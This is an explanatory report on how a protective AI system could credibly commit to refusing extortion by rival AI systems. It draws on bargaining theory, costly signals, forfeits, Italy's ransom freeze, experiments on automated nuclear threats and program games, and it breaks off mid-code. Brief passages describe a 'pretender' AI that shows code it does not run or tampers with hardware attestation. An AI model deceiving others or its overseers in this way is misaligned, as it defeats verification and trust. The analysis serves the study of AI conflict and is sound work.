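# How a protective AI could prove to rival AI systems that it will not yield to threats

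## How a refusal to yield can deter a threat

Extortion means threatening harm in order to obtain something. One defence is a standing policy of refusing every demand that comes with a threat, so that anyone considering a threat expects to gain nothing by making it. Governments that pay no ransom for kidnapped citizens rely on this reasoning. It could also matter when one AI system guards a group of people and a rival system considers threatening them to make the guardian give something up, such as computing capacity or control of a network. The rival has little reason to make the threat if it expects a refusal, but it may go ahead if it expects the guardian to give in. If the guardian then refuses, it exposes people to the harm it was meant to prevent.

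In this section, the threatener is the system that makes the threat, and the protector is the protective AI. Yielding means meeting the demand made under threat, and refusing means not meeting it, whatever the threatener does afterwards. An AI system's "belief" here means only the probability it assigns to an outcome when it chooses what to do.

There is no known case of one AI system extorting another in this way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat coercion and extortion as future risks. They describe threats against people, such as releasing private information gathered by AI surveillance, and threats against AI systems that act for people, such as hacking a system to limit its resources. Evidence on how refusal deters threats therefore has to come from game theory, human conflicts and experiments with current language models.

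### The threat game

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Bob is in the protector's position, though to keep the example simple, the harm would fall on him rather than on people in his care.

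Alice first decides whether to make the threat. If she does, Bob yields or refuses. If he refuses, Alice decides whether to carry it out.

| What happens | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob yields | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | −$500 | −$10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press it | 0 | 0 |

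Game theorists solve such a game from the last move backwards. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing, so she would not press it if she decided at that point on money alone. If Bob were sure of this, he would refuse, and if Alice foresaw his refusal, she would not threaten him. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that someone who makes this kind of threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after it, but does have an incentive to bind himself to carrying it out, because the threat itself wins the concession. Alice might, for example, rig the button to go off by itself unless $1,000 arrives by noon.

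If Alice is sure to follow through, Bob loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing, so he does better to pay. Paying can still be better if he is unsure. If he thinks she will press the button with probability *q*, refusing costs him $10,000 × *q* on average, which is more than $1,000 if *q* exceeds one tenth.

Alice therefore has reason to doubt a refusal that Bob announces in advance. Before any threat, Bob benefits from saying he will never pay, whether or not he means it. Once he faces a threat that is certain to be carried out, paying leaves him $9,000 better off than keeping his word, and Alice can work this out too. A protector that values the people it guards faces even more doubt, because the more weight it gives their safety, the more it loses by refusing and the more plausible it seems that it will give in.

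Bob may still have sound reasons to refuse. Baumann points out that Bob can lose much more than the sum demanded by giving in, since a payment encourages others to make similar threats. If paying once would bring enough further demands, Bob could lose less by refusing, even when the threat is certain to be carried out. This depends on who is watching and how often such threats arise, and Alice may judge both differently from Bob.

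### The cut-off belief

Alice does not need to know what Bob will do. She needs only an estimate. Let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that Bob will yield. Let *D* be her demand and *c* what it costs her to carry out the threat, and assume that she always does carry it out after a refusal. With probability *p* she gains *D*, and with probability 1 − *p* she loses *c*, so the threat pays on average when

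*pD* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *D*).

The fraction on the right is the cut-off belief. The threatener expects to gain from making the threat only if the probability of yielding is above it. With a cost of $500 and a demand of $1,000, it is 500/1,500, or one third. Bob can therefore deter Alice if she thinks the chance that he will refuse is above two thirds, even if she isn't certain. Baumann says that extortion works well only when the threatener can gain much more than he can lose. Here the ratio of possible gain to possible loss is two to one.

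Bob's $10,000 does not appear in the formula. The size of the harm affects Alice's calculation only through *p*, since Bob is more likely to pay if he stands to lose more. A threatener that can do enormous damage at low cost is therefore dangerous, because the low cost reduces the cut-off and the damage raises the chance of yielding.

Anything that makes a failed threat cost Alice more helps Bob. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, the game is equivalent to one in which Alice's button costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. The cut-off rises to 2,500/3,500, or about 71 per cent. But once Alice has pressed her button, pressing his own would cost Bob money and gain him nothing, so his counterthreat, like his refusal, works only if Alice believes it.

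The calculation so far has Alice paying $500 whenever Bob refuses, but a failed threat can cost less. Suppose she drops the threat when he refuses, and the attempt costs her only $50 in wasted preparation and lost goodwill. (Baumann sets aside the cost of making threats for simplicity, so this variant goes beyond his example.) The cut-off then falls to 50/1,050, or about 5 per cent, so Alice will make the threat unless she is more than 95 per cent sure that Bob will refuse. If a failed threat cost her nothing, the cut-off would be zero, and any chance of payment would make the attempt worthwhile.

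| Version of the game | Demand | Cost of a failed threat | Cut-off belief | Confidence in refusal needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice always presses the button | $1,000 | $500 | 33% | 67% |
| Bob is certain to press a button in reply | $1,000 | $2,500 | 71% | 29% |
| Alice walks away after a refusal | $1,000 | $50 | 5% | 95% |
| Alice presses the button over a small demand | $100 | $500 | 83% | 17% |

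If Alice intends to walk away when Bob refuses, she is bluffing, and he would lose nothing by refusing. But Bob often cannot tell whether she is bluffing, and in the original game a one-in-ten chance that she is serious is enough to make him give in. Threateners that lose little when a threat fails are therefore harder for a protector to deter, while a moderately convincing refusal is enough against one that loses a lot each time.

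A threatener choosing how much to demand faces a trade-off, because a larger demand lowers the cut-off but also makes the target less likely to yield. In the last row of the table, where Alice demands $9,000, the cut-off is only about 5 per cent, even if she always presses the button. But Bob would pay that much only if he were more than 90 per cent sure that she would follow through.

The formula also assumes that Alice loses by carrying out the threat, which is not always true. Baumann notes that members of a mafia can gain respect by following through, and that carrying out one threat makes later ones more believable. If those gains exceed the $500, Alice profits even if Bob is certain to refuse, so his reputation for refusing does not protect him. Refusal does much less to deter a threatener that wants the harm itself, or the fear it spreads, than one that wants the concession.

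### Refusing, being legible and being credible

Alice can be wrong about what Bob would do. A genuine refuser is a protector that would refuse under threat, while a pretender claims it would refuse but would yield. A policy is legible if an outsider can discover it by inspection, testing or observation, and credible if the adversary believes the protector will carry it out. Hammond and colleagues similarly call a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through.

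Of the three properties, only credibility is used to calculate the cut-off. The other two matter because they can make the refusal credible, and because the actual policy determines what happens if a rival makes a threat anyway.

A time lock on a bank vault has all of them. The manager cannot open the vault before the set hour, and robbers know how such locks work, so threatening the manager is pointless. Schelling compares it to the trucks of his day with signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and the lock. The sign matters as much as the lock, because without it a robber would threaten the driver before learning that the driver could not open the lock.

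A genuine policy can fail to deter if the other side does not understand or believe it, as happened to China in the autumn of 1950. As United Nations forces under American command advanced through North Korea, the Chinese government tried to warn Washington that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. The warning was sincere, but the Americans kept advancing towards the Chinese border. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that they would never have advanced in such an exposed formation had they received the warning correctly, though he cannot say whether they missed, misunderstood or disbelieved it. China was threatening to fight, not refusing to give in to a threat, but a genuine refuser whom nobody believes also ends up in the confrontation that its policy should have prevented.

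A real commitment can fail to deter because it is secret. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically poison the atmosphere after a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, but has not yet told the Americans. The machine is real, but it deters nobody because nobody outside the Soviet Union knows it exists.

Making a constraint public does not guarantee that others will believe it either. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) imagines an American president who tells a foreign leader that Congress will not let him concede. The constitutional limit is real and public, but a leader used to totalitarian government may refuse to believe that a legislature meaningfully constrains a president. The president's policy is then, in this report's terms, genuine and legible but not credible. The constraint produces the deadlock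 it was supposed to avoid, because the president cannot give way and the other side keeps waiting for him to do so.

At the other extreme, a pretender can deter a threat if everybody believes him. In Schelling's example, from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks safely past the London police. He keeps one hand in his pocket on a rubber ball, and says that squeezing it would blow up himself and anyone near him. By his own account, the policemen's belief that he would use the explosive protects him, and the explosive alone would not. Schelling leaves open whether the man is a fanatic or a faker, which would affect the chemist's safety only if a policeman tried to grab him.

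The major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransom for hostages, but according to Baumann only the United States and the United Kingdom keep to it, while others have paid for abducted citizens. Because all the signatories made the same promise, a kidnapper could not tell from the promise alone which of them would pay. Once a kidnapper learns that a country has paid, he can see that it yields, and its signature does little to protect its citizens abroad.

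### Why a commitment has to be communicated

Bob can back up an announced policy with a commitment, a step taken in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Schelling's example is a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay $20,000, so the buyer can't persuade him just by saying that $16,000 is the limit. Instead, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now really $16,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract.

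Bob could use the same device. If Alice is certain to carry out her threat, refusing costs him $10,000 and paying costs $1,000, so a contract that made him forfeit more than $9,000 for paying would make refusing cheaper. Baumann also mentions that potential victims may deliberately make giving in worse for themselves. But if Alice threatens Bob anyway and follows through, he loses $10,000, whereas without the contract he could have paid her $1,000. The contract may also not hold. Schelling notes that the house seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and Alice might do the same with the other party to Bob's contract.

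The game of chicken is the standard illustration of what a commitment can achieve. In Collins's version, from *Strategic moves and commitment*, two drivers head straight for each other. The first to swerve loses, and if neither swerves, both die. Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight, so the game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other does not. Then one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. That car can now only go straight, and the other driver, who saw the wheel thrown out, must swerve or die.

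Slantchev works through a crisis game with the same structure. A player who escalates while the other backs down gains 1, and the one who backs down loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5; if neither does, nothing changes. The game has three equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In two of them, one player escalates and the other backs down. In the third, each player escalates with a probability of one fifth, so both escalate 4 per cent of the time and each player's average result is −0.2. If one player can first destroy its own option of backing down, in full view of the other, the other does best to back down, and the committed player gains 1.

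In the same example, the commitment does not help if the other player fails to notice it. An opponent who thinks the game is unchanged still escalates one time in five, while the committed player now escalates every time. The committed player's average is one fifth of −5 plus four fifths of 1, which is −0.2, the same as before. The chance of disaster rises from 4 per cent to 20 per cent.

Schelling insists that a commitment must be communicated persuasively to the other party as well as made. If the other side cannot see or understand it, the committed party has given up flexibility for nothing. The time to show obstinacy, he writes, is before the threat is made, because disbelief does no good once a messenger has arrived with a threat to which the sender is already bound. In one of his examples, police officers write a car's licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before they speak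 to the driver, so that by the time the driver could threaten anything, the officer can no longer give way.

Speed matters because both sides can bind themselves. If Alice rigs her button before she hears of Bob's contract, and Bob signs before he hears of the button, they make the worst outcome certain even though each hoped to prevent it. Schelling describes the same accident between two people bargaining by post whose final offers cross in the mail. Better information doesn't automatically favour the defender either, since Baumann finds no obvious winner even between agents that can read each other's source code.

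The nearest human counterparts to a protector's refusal are probably standing military orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949, which Schelling cites, required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, to treat any order to stop issued in the government's name as false, and to keep resisting despite threats to bomb the country in retaliation. A Swiss order of April 1940, printed in every soldier's service book, declared that Switzerland would fight and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Both orders settle in advance how the army will respond to threats against the people it defends, and both try to stop a last-minute instruction to give in from taking effect. Their purpose seems to have been discipline and morale at home, but Schelling thinks they could also have added to deterrence if the enemy understood them.

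A protector can try to convince a threatener that it will refuse in four main ways. It can send costly signals, which are actions that a pretender would lose too much by copying. It can let the threatener read its source code and see the refusal there. Because it could show one program and run another, it can also offer verification of the running system, such as a hardware-signed statement of which software is loaded. And it can build up a record of refusing when threatened. A pretender can try each of these too. It might send the signal because it would gain more from the reputation than it would lose, show code that it does not run, tamper with the hardware that signs the statement, or refuse a series of small threats and then yield to a large one.

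## Telling a genuine refuser from a pretender

A pretender has as much reason as a genuine refuser to announce that it never yields, so the announcement alone gives a threatener almost no information. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about governments. A government that would back down has the same incentive to say it will fight as one that really would.

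A claim that any protector can easily make can still deter threats if enough of the protectors making it are sincere. Suppose Alice deals with a hundred protectors in Bob's position. As before, she demands $1,000 from each, can do each $10,000 of harm, and carrying out a threat costs her $500. The genuine refusers might refuse because they expect one payment to bring further demands worth more than $10,000, or because their designers gave them no other option. The pretenders would pay. All hundred say they never yield, because staying silent would reveal a protector to be a pretender.

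When both types behave alike, which game theorists call pooling, Alice can judge only by the overall proportions. If 70 of the hundred are genuine, threatening any one of them earns her 0.3 × $1,000 and costs her 0.7 × $500 on average, a net loss of $50, so she threatens nobody and the 30 pretenders are safe. If only 60 are genuine, the same calculation gives a net gain of $100, so she threatens all of them. The 40 pretenders pay $1,000 each, and the 60 genuine refusers suffer $10,000 of harm each because she did not believe them. The bluff works only while more than two thirds of the protectors are genuine.

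Genuine refusers lose the most when their claim is not believed, so they have a strong reason to look for an action that pretenders would not copy. If they find one, the two types behave differently, which game theorists call separation, and Alice can tell them apart.

### Spending money in advance

A genuine refuser can distinguish itself from a pretender by wasting money in public. Suppose Alice threatens every protector except those that have visibly destroyed $1,100 of their own property. A pretender won't destroy the property, because giving in to Alice costs it only $1,000. A genuine refuser will, because otherwise it faces a threat that ends in $10,000 of harm. Alice then has no reason to change her behaviour, since the protectors she leaves alone really would refuse her.

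Any sum between $1,000 and $10,000 has this effect. Below $1,000 a pretender would rather copy the signal than pay the demand, and above $10,000 a genuine refuser would rather suffer the harm. If 60 genuine refusers each spend $1,100, they waste $66,000 in total and avoid $600,000 of harm.

The signal always costs more than the demands it wards off, even if it works against many threats. If one signal protected its sender from ten threats of $1,000 each, a pretender would save $10,000 by copying it, so the signal would have to cost more than $10,000 to deter pretenders.

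Whether spending can separate a genuine refuser from a pretender also depends on why the genuine one refuses. The refusers in this example care about the harm and would pay a lot to prevent the threat. But a protector might refuse because it cares little about the people it guards. If it counts the harm to them as a loss of only $800, it will refuse a $1,000 demand, but it will also spend at most $800 to avoid being threatened. A pretender would spend up to $1,000, so it could match anything this protector spends, and spending would not distinguish them.

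Patell and Guest (2026) find a similar failure in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince rival governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would gain more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, because it could exploit its advantage later. It would therefore match any sum a restrained government was willing to spend.

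A pretender may also be able to fake the sacrifice. Alice can see the market price of the destroyed property but not its value to its owner. An AI system that publicly gives up $1,100 of computing time loses very little if the machines would otherwise have been idle. Patell and Guest raise the related worry that if AI brings rapid economic growth, sums that look large today may look trivial later. They also point out that a government's intentions can change after it has sent a signal. The same problem would affect an AI protector whose developer retrains or replaces it, since the old version's spending is poor evidence about the new one.

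### A penalty for yielding

A protector can arrange to lose money only if it yields, like the house buyer in Schelling's example who bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price. A genuine refuser never loses the bet, so the proof costs it nothing.

Whether a pretender copies it depends on how often somebody would put it to the test. Suppose one threatener in five cannot be deterred, perhaps because it profits from carrying out threats. The other four stay away from any protector they believe. A pretender that signs a forfeit of *F* dollars then faces a threat one time in five, and each time loses *F* plus the $1,000 demand. If it does not sign, every threatener recognises it as a pretender and it loses $1,000 for certain. Signing is the worse choice when

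(*F* + 1,000) / 5 > 1,000, which is the same as *F* > 4,000.

A forfeit above $4,000 therefore keeps pretenders from imitating genuine refusers. A forfeit above $9,000, like the one in the contract Bob could sign, makes refusing cheaper than yielding, so a pretender that signs such a contract becomes a genuine refuser.

In the example, a pretender would not volunteer for the forfeit, because refusing the fifth of threateners that cannot be deterred would cost it $2,000 on average, twice what it loses by not signing. Somebody else, such as its developer, would have to impose the forfeit. A pretender would accept one willingly only if fewer than one threatener in ten were undeterrable.

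| Threateners that cannot be deterred | Advance spending needed to separate | Forfeit needed to separate | A pretender's response to a forfeit above $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | over $500 | over $1,000 | declines, since refusing would cost $5,000 on average |
| 1 in 5 | over $800 | over $4,000 | declines, since refusing would cost $2,000 on average |
| 1 in 20 | over $950 | no amount separates | accepts, and becomes a genuine refuser at an average cost of $500 |

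Advance spending can be below $1,000 here because it buys less safety when some threateners come anyway. By contrast, a forfeit has to be larger when tests are rarer. A numerical illustration by Sawada and colleagues shows the same pattern, with a maximum available penalty of 0.6 units. A penalty of about 0.53 is enough when two fifths of challengers can be deterred, but when two thirds can be, the required penalty is 1.02, which exceeds the maximum.

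Alice can get around a forfeit that is only just large enough by demanding less. Suppose a pretender has agreed to forfeit $9,500 if it yields, and Alice threatens it with $10,000 of harm. It would refuse a demand for $1,000, because yielding would cost $10,500. But if she demands $400, yielding costs $9,900, so it pays. Only a forfeit larger than the threatened harm would make it refuse every demand, and Alice may be able to threaten a greater harm.

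Someone also has to impose the penalty for yielding. Between governments, this usually falls to voters and allies, who may punish a leader for breaking a public promise. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs. Sawada and colleagues cite evidence that they exist, but report much weaker evidence that they are usually large enough to hold anyone to a promise. An AI protector might face very small audience costs, because the people it saved by yielding would have little wish to punish it.

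A deposit avoids this difficulty. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow, where the owner gets them back if it keeps its promise and loses them if it doesn't. A protector that deposited $5,000 this way would not need an indignant audience, but it would need a holder that could not be bribed or threatened into returning the money after a broken promise.

### What governments choose

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, gave these two methods their usual names. A government sinks costs when it pays for something in advance, whatever happens later, and ties its hands when it sets up a penalty that it will suffer only if it fails to follow through. He analysed a game for each method, and in neither game does a leader bluff by sending the signal and then backing down when challenged. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater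 risk of war.

In the $1,000 example, where one threatener in five is undeterrable, a genuine refuser has to spend more than $800 to prove itself in advance. A $4,100 forfeit costs it nothing, because it never yields. The extra risk of war comes from penalties so large that they force a reluctant party to fight. If a developer imposes a $9,500 forfeit on every protector, former pretenders also refuse, and the undeterrable threateners carry out threats that a payment would have ended.

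Real measures often combine the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the chances of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Similarly, a protector that built shelters for the people it guards would pay for them now and then lose less by refusing. If the shelters reduced the possible harm from $10,000 to $900, even a pretender would refuse a demand for $1,000.

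Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments since 1945 have mostly avoided tying their hands, despite the theoretical advantage. They want to be able to stay out of a war that turns out to be the wrong one, so they prefer to sink costs. He finds that every alliance treaty of the period is worded flexibly enough for a signatory to stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. He also finds that no government, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has made a threat more believable by giving a computer the power to start a war.

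If Reiter is right, a party's reluctance to bind itself is weak evidence that it is a pretender. A developer that sincerely wants its protective AI to refuse to yield may still keep an override for a threat nobody foresaw. A threatener that knows about the override can direct its demand at the person or group controlling it.

### Removing the ability to yield

A protector that cannot pay a threatener does not need a penalty for paying. Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals, which convey information or change incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make an action very difficult or impossible. A party that has really foreclosed an option cannot use it even if its intentions change. If the protector cannot pay even a small sum, the threatener also gains nothing by lowering its demand.

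Italy tried something close to this with kidnapping. Before 1991, magistrates could freeze the assets of a victim's family to prevent it from paying a ransom. A law of March 1991 made the freeze mandatory. It covered the victim, the spouse, and relatives and in-laws living with them, according to the text of a later bill in the Senato della Repubblica, the upper house of parliament. The law was meant to work whether or not families were willing to pay, so nobody had to find out which of them were. Campaigners elsewhere saw it as a model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombians Hope Bill Will Take Kidnaping Trade Hostage*, a Colombian foundation collected more than a million signatures for a bill that included a similar freeze.

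Kidnapping almost disappeared in Italy, but most of the decline came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) count 511 kidnappings for ransom nationwide between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year. Between 1985 and 1994 there were 102, about ten a year. They consider the law a weak explanation for the decline. Kidnappers also faced harsher prison terms, armed police operations and hostile television coverage, and the drugs trade was more profitable. Families still tried every way of paying, and ransom payments probably continued, some of them secretly.

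The evidence on how long kidnappers held their victims is mixed. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) analysed 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 and found significantly shorter captivity under the mandatory freeze. The analysis left out victims who died, so it cannot show whether the freeze made kidnapping more dangerous. Barbieri and Mete give national averages of 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s, but add that kidnappings grew longer while the law was being prepared and introduced. An Italian crime reporter claimed in 1998 that captivity had doubled since the law was passed.

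He was writing about the industrialist Giuseppe Soffiantini, whose case exposed the law's main weakness. The Independent's *Kidnap makes an ass of Italy's ransom law* reports that Sardinian bandits held him for eight months and cut off both his ears. The family could not use its own money, so it began collecting from friends, whose assets the law did not cover. A magistrate then released the family's assets by special order, and Soffiantini's best friend delivered 5 billion lire, about £2 million, in two suitcases. The justice minister defended the law by citing the small number of kidnappings since 1991, though kidnappings had already declined before then. The later Senate bill would have made the freeze discretionary again.

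The Italian freeze had two gaps that would also matter for an AI protector. Someone the law did not cover could pay, and an official could lift the freeze. A developer might remove a protector's authority to hand over computing capacity, but this would achieve little if a second system could hand it over instead. It would also achieve little if an engineer could restore the authority within an hour, because the threatener would then pressure the engineer.

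A threatener would also have to believe that no such routes exist. Patell and Guest think rival governments would need assurance about the AI systems they know of, and assurance that there are no secret ones. They consider both very hard to verify, and add that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A protector has a somewhat easier task, since it only has to bring Alice's estimate of the chance that it will yield below her cut-off.

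### Committing to a signalling rule

Sawada and colleagues propose a different kind of commitment, one that binds a defender's signals but leaves it free to fight or give way. In their model, a challenger wants something the defender holds, and the defender may or may not value it enough to fight for it. Before the defender learns how much it will value it, it publicly adopts a rule that fixes which costly action it will take at each level of value. It then learns the value and acts as the rule requires. The challenger sees the action and decides whether to attack.

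A binding rule lets a genuine refuser identify itself with a much less burdensome signal. The pretender cannot copy the signal under such a rule, so the two actions only have to look different. Without the rule, the signal has to be burdensome enough to deter a pretender that is free to copy it.

Suppose 60 of 100 protectors are genuine refusers, one in five threateners cannot be deterred, and the smallest expense an outsider can notice is $10. Without a rule, each genuine refuser must spend just over $800, which averages about $480 per protector across all 100. With a rule that requires genuine refusers to spend $10, the average falls to $6.

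The rule can save more money by making the pretenders pay. There are only 40 of them, so the average expense falls to $4. Spending money now shows that a protector would yield, and spending nothing shows that it would refuse. Sawada and colleagues call this a reversal of meaning. They find that it is better whenever more than half of the possible protectors would refuse, since the rarer type should pay.

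The table compares the methods under the same assumptions. The average loss includes money spent, demands paid, forfeits and harm, with harm counted at $10,000.

| Method | Average loss per protector | Protectors that suffer the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | $6,400 | 60% |
| Forfeit limited to $1,000 | $3,400 | 30% |
| Just over $800 spent in advance | $2,080 | 12% |
| Forfeit above $9,000 imposed on all | $2,000 | 20% |
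| Binding rule with a $10 signal | $1,604 | 12% |
| Forfeit just over $4,000 | $1,600 | 12% |

The $1,000 forfeit works badly because it is too small to stop bluffing. In equilibrium, 30 of the 40 pretenders sign it too, so exactly two thirds of the signers are genuine and Alice does equally well by threatening signers or leaving them alone. Signers face a threat half the time, so a pretender loses an average of $1,000 by signing (half of $2,000), the same as it would lose by not signing. Genuine refusers are also threatened half the time, whereas only the undeterrable fifth would threaten them if Alice could tell them from pretenders.

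The general results of Sawada and colleagues follow the same order. A sufficiently strong penalty gives the defender a better average result than any form of advance spending, with or without a rule. If only weak penalties are available, the signalling rule does better, whatever the share of resolute defenders, and leads to fewer wars. Making a penalty slightly stronger can make things worse if it is still too weak to discourage bluffing, because bluffers then suffer a larger penalty when challenged.

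These results assume that each increase in the challenger's confidence that the defender will fight helps the defender more than the last. Sawada and colleagues show that this holds for several common distributions of challengers, provided the challengers value the prize enough relative to the cost of war. It does not hold in the simpler example, where every deterrable threatener has the same cut-off. The best rule in that example would be less honest, and could give the same signal to all 60 genuine refusers and 29 of the 40 pretenders. Alice would know that just over 67 per cent of these 89 were genuine, and would leave them all alone.

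The rule is hard to make binding because a protector that turns out to be a pretender is supposed to reveal it, and would then be better off breaking the rule. Sawada and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. First, a government could write the rule into law and leave its agencies to carry it out. They point to existing plans that link levels of threat to visible and costly steps, such as the American DEFCON system of military alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the Soviet Union would notice any reduction in the alert and that maintaining it was using up large amounts of spare parts. The second is an automated system that assesses the government's resolve and takes the prescribed action itself.

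A developer could install a program, separate from the AI protector, that automatically signals how the protector is likely to respond to a threat. The developer may not know in advance which people the protector will guard, whether they will have shelter, or how much the resources it controls will matter, so the program would check these facts after deployment and then publish the signal. The protector would still choose its response, but it could not alter the signal to misreport how it was likely to choose.

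This would help only if the threatener knew that the program was running and that nobody could change it. Sawada and colleagues leave for later research the case where a defender can sometimes change its plan or intervene in the algorithm. The developer would also have to accept that the program exposes some protectors as likely to yield, which leaves the people they guard worse off even though the rule benefits the group as a whole.

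### Whether people believe automated commitments

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Delegating Destruction* (2026), in which Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

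The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to read one version or the other. Those who read about the automated system gave a probability 12.3 percentage points higher that Russia would launch a nuclear strike if NATO crossed the line. Of this group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. But automation was far from decisive, since between 42 and 47 per cent of each group still supported crossing the line.

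In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and weaker wording, which no longer said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible. The difference in their willingness to defy it was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. They found the two threats equally credible, putting the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in both cases, but their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought that backing down from one would be easier to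 explain to voters.

| Sample | Effect of automation on perceived chance of a nuclear strike | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public | higher | no significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament | no significant difference | about 9 points lower |

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the work, also compares these explicit threats with an ambiguous one that did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents found the explicit threats more credible and were more willing to give in to them, whether or not a computer was in charge. However, the intelligence agencies had confirmed the explicit threats, so this does not show that talk alone persuades people.

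The experiments tested threats to cause harm but did not test refusals to yield. Automation may affect the two in similar ways, since a machine can be built to ignore both the horror of launching a weapon and the pressure to save hostages. But a person who finds an automated launch frightening might find an automated refusal less convincing.

The judges were also human, and part of the effect may come from how unfamiliar it is to hand such a decision to a computer. In the first study, respondents put the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher when the system was automated. An AI making threats already expects to deal with a machine, so it would learn little from hearing that the protector is automated. It would need to know what the protector's program does when threatened and who can change it, and it would have no intelligence agency to confirm the answer.

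## Refusal written into source code that the adversary can read

A developer could publish the source code of its protective AI. A threatener could then read how the protector responds to threats instead of judging it by its promises or spending. Game theorists study this situation with program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action for its own player.

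The usual example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other player $3. Taking the dollar is better whatever the other player does, so both end up with $1 when they could have had $3 each. The economist Preston McAfee described a solution in the 1980s, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its name. Each player submits a program that gives $3 if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise takes $1. Both then receive $3. A player who submits any other program gets at most $1, because the opposing program takes the dollar.

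A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by replacing only its own program. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any result the original game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the other player did its worst. Bob cannot stop Alice from pressing her button, so his minimum is very low. The theorem therefore allows results in which he pays her as well as the one in which she leaves him alone.

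Comparing texts is fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on program games, told Filan (2026) in the podcast episode *49* that one extra space would make two such programs fail to match. He also compared a government's rule against negotiating with terrorists to a line in the country's source code. Foreign governments and kidnappers can read that line but not the rest of the program, which includes the ministers who decide whether to follow it.

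### The threat game as two programs

In the threat game, Alice's program decides whether to threaten Bob, and Bob's program decides how to respond. As before, she demands $1,000, does $10,000 of harm after a refusal, and pays $500 to do it. Bob can deter her with a program of one line if hers looks for a refusal before it acts:

```
def bob(alice_code):
    return REFUSE

def alice(bob_code):
    if can_prove(bob_code, "bob refuses alice"):
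        return LEAVE_ALONE
    return THREATEN
```

The function `can_prove` searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that Bob's program returns REFUSE when it faces Alice's. It finds one, so Alice leaves Bob alone and neither loses anything.

These two programs are an equilibrium. If Bob switched to a program that pays, Alice's search would fail, she would threaten him, and he would lose $1,000. If he switched to a program that refuses but is too tangled for her to analyse, he would lose $10,000. If Alice switched to a program that threatens him anyway, she would lose $500. (A program for Alice that threatens whatever it reads, together with a program for Bob that pays, is an equilibrium too.)

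The proof reduces *p*, Alice's estimate of the probability that Bob will yield, to zero. Zero is below the cut-off belief of any threatener that loses something when a threat fails. But the proof is about the published text, so it deters Alice only if she also believes that this text is the program that controls Bob's money.

Bob's one-line program is a constant program, which means that it ignores its input and always gives the same output. No policy is easier to verify. Compare it with a program that responds more cleverly to threats:

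```
def clever_bob(alice_code):
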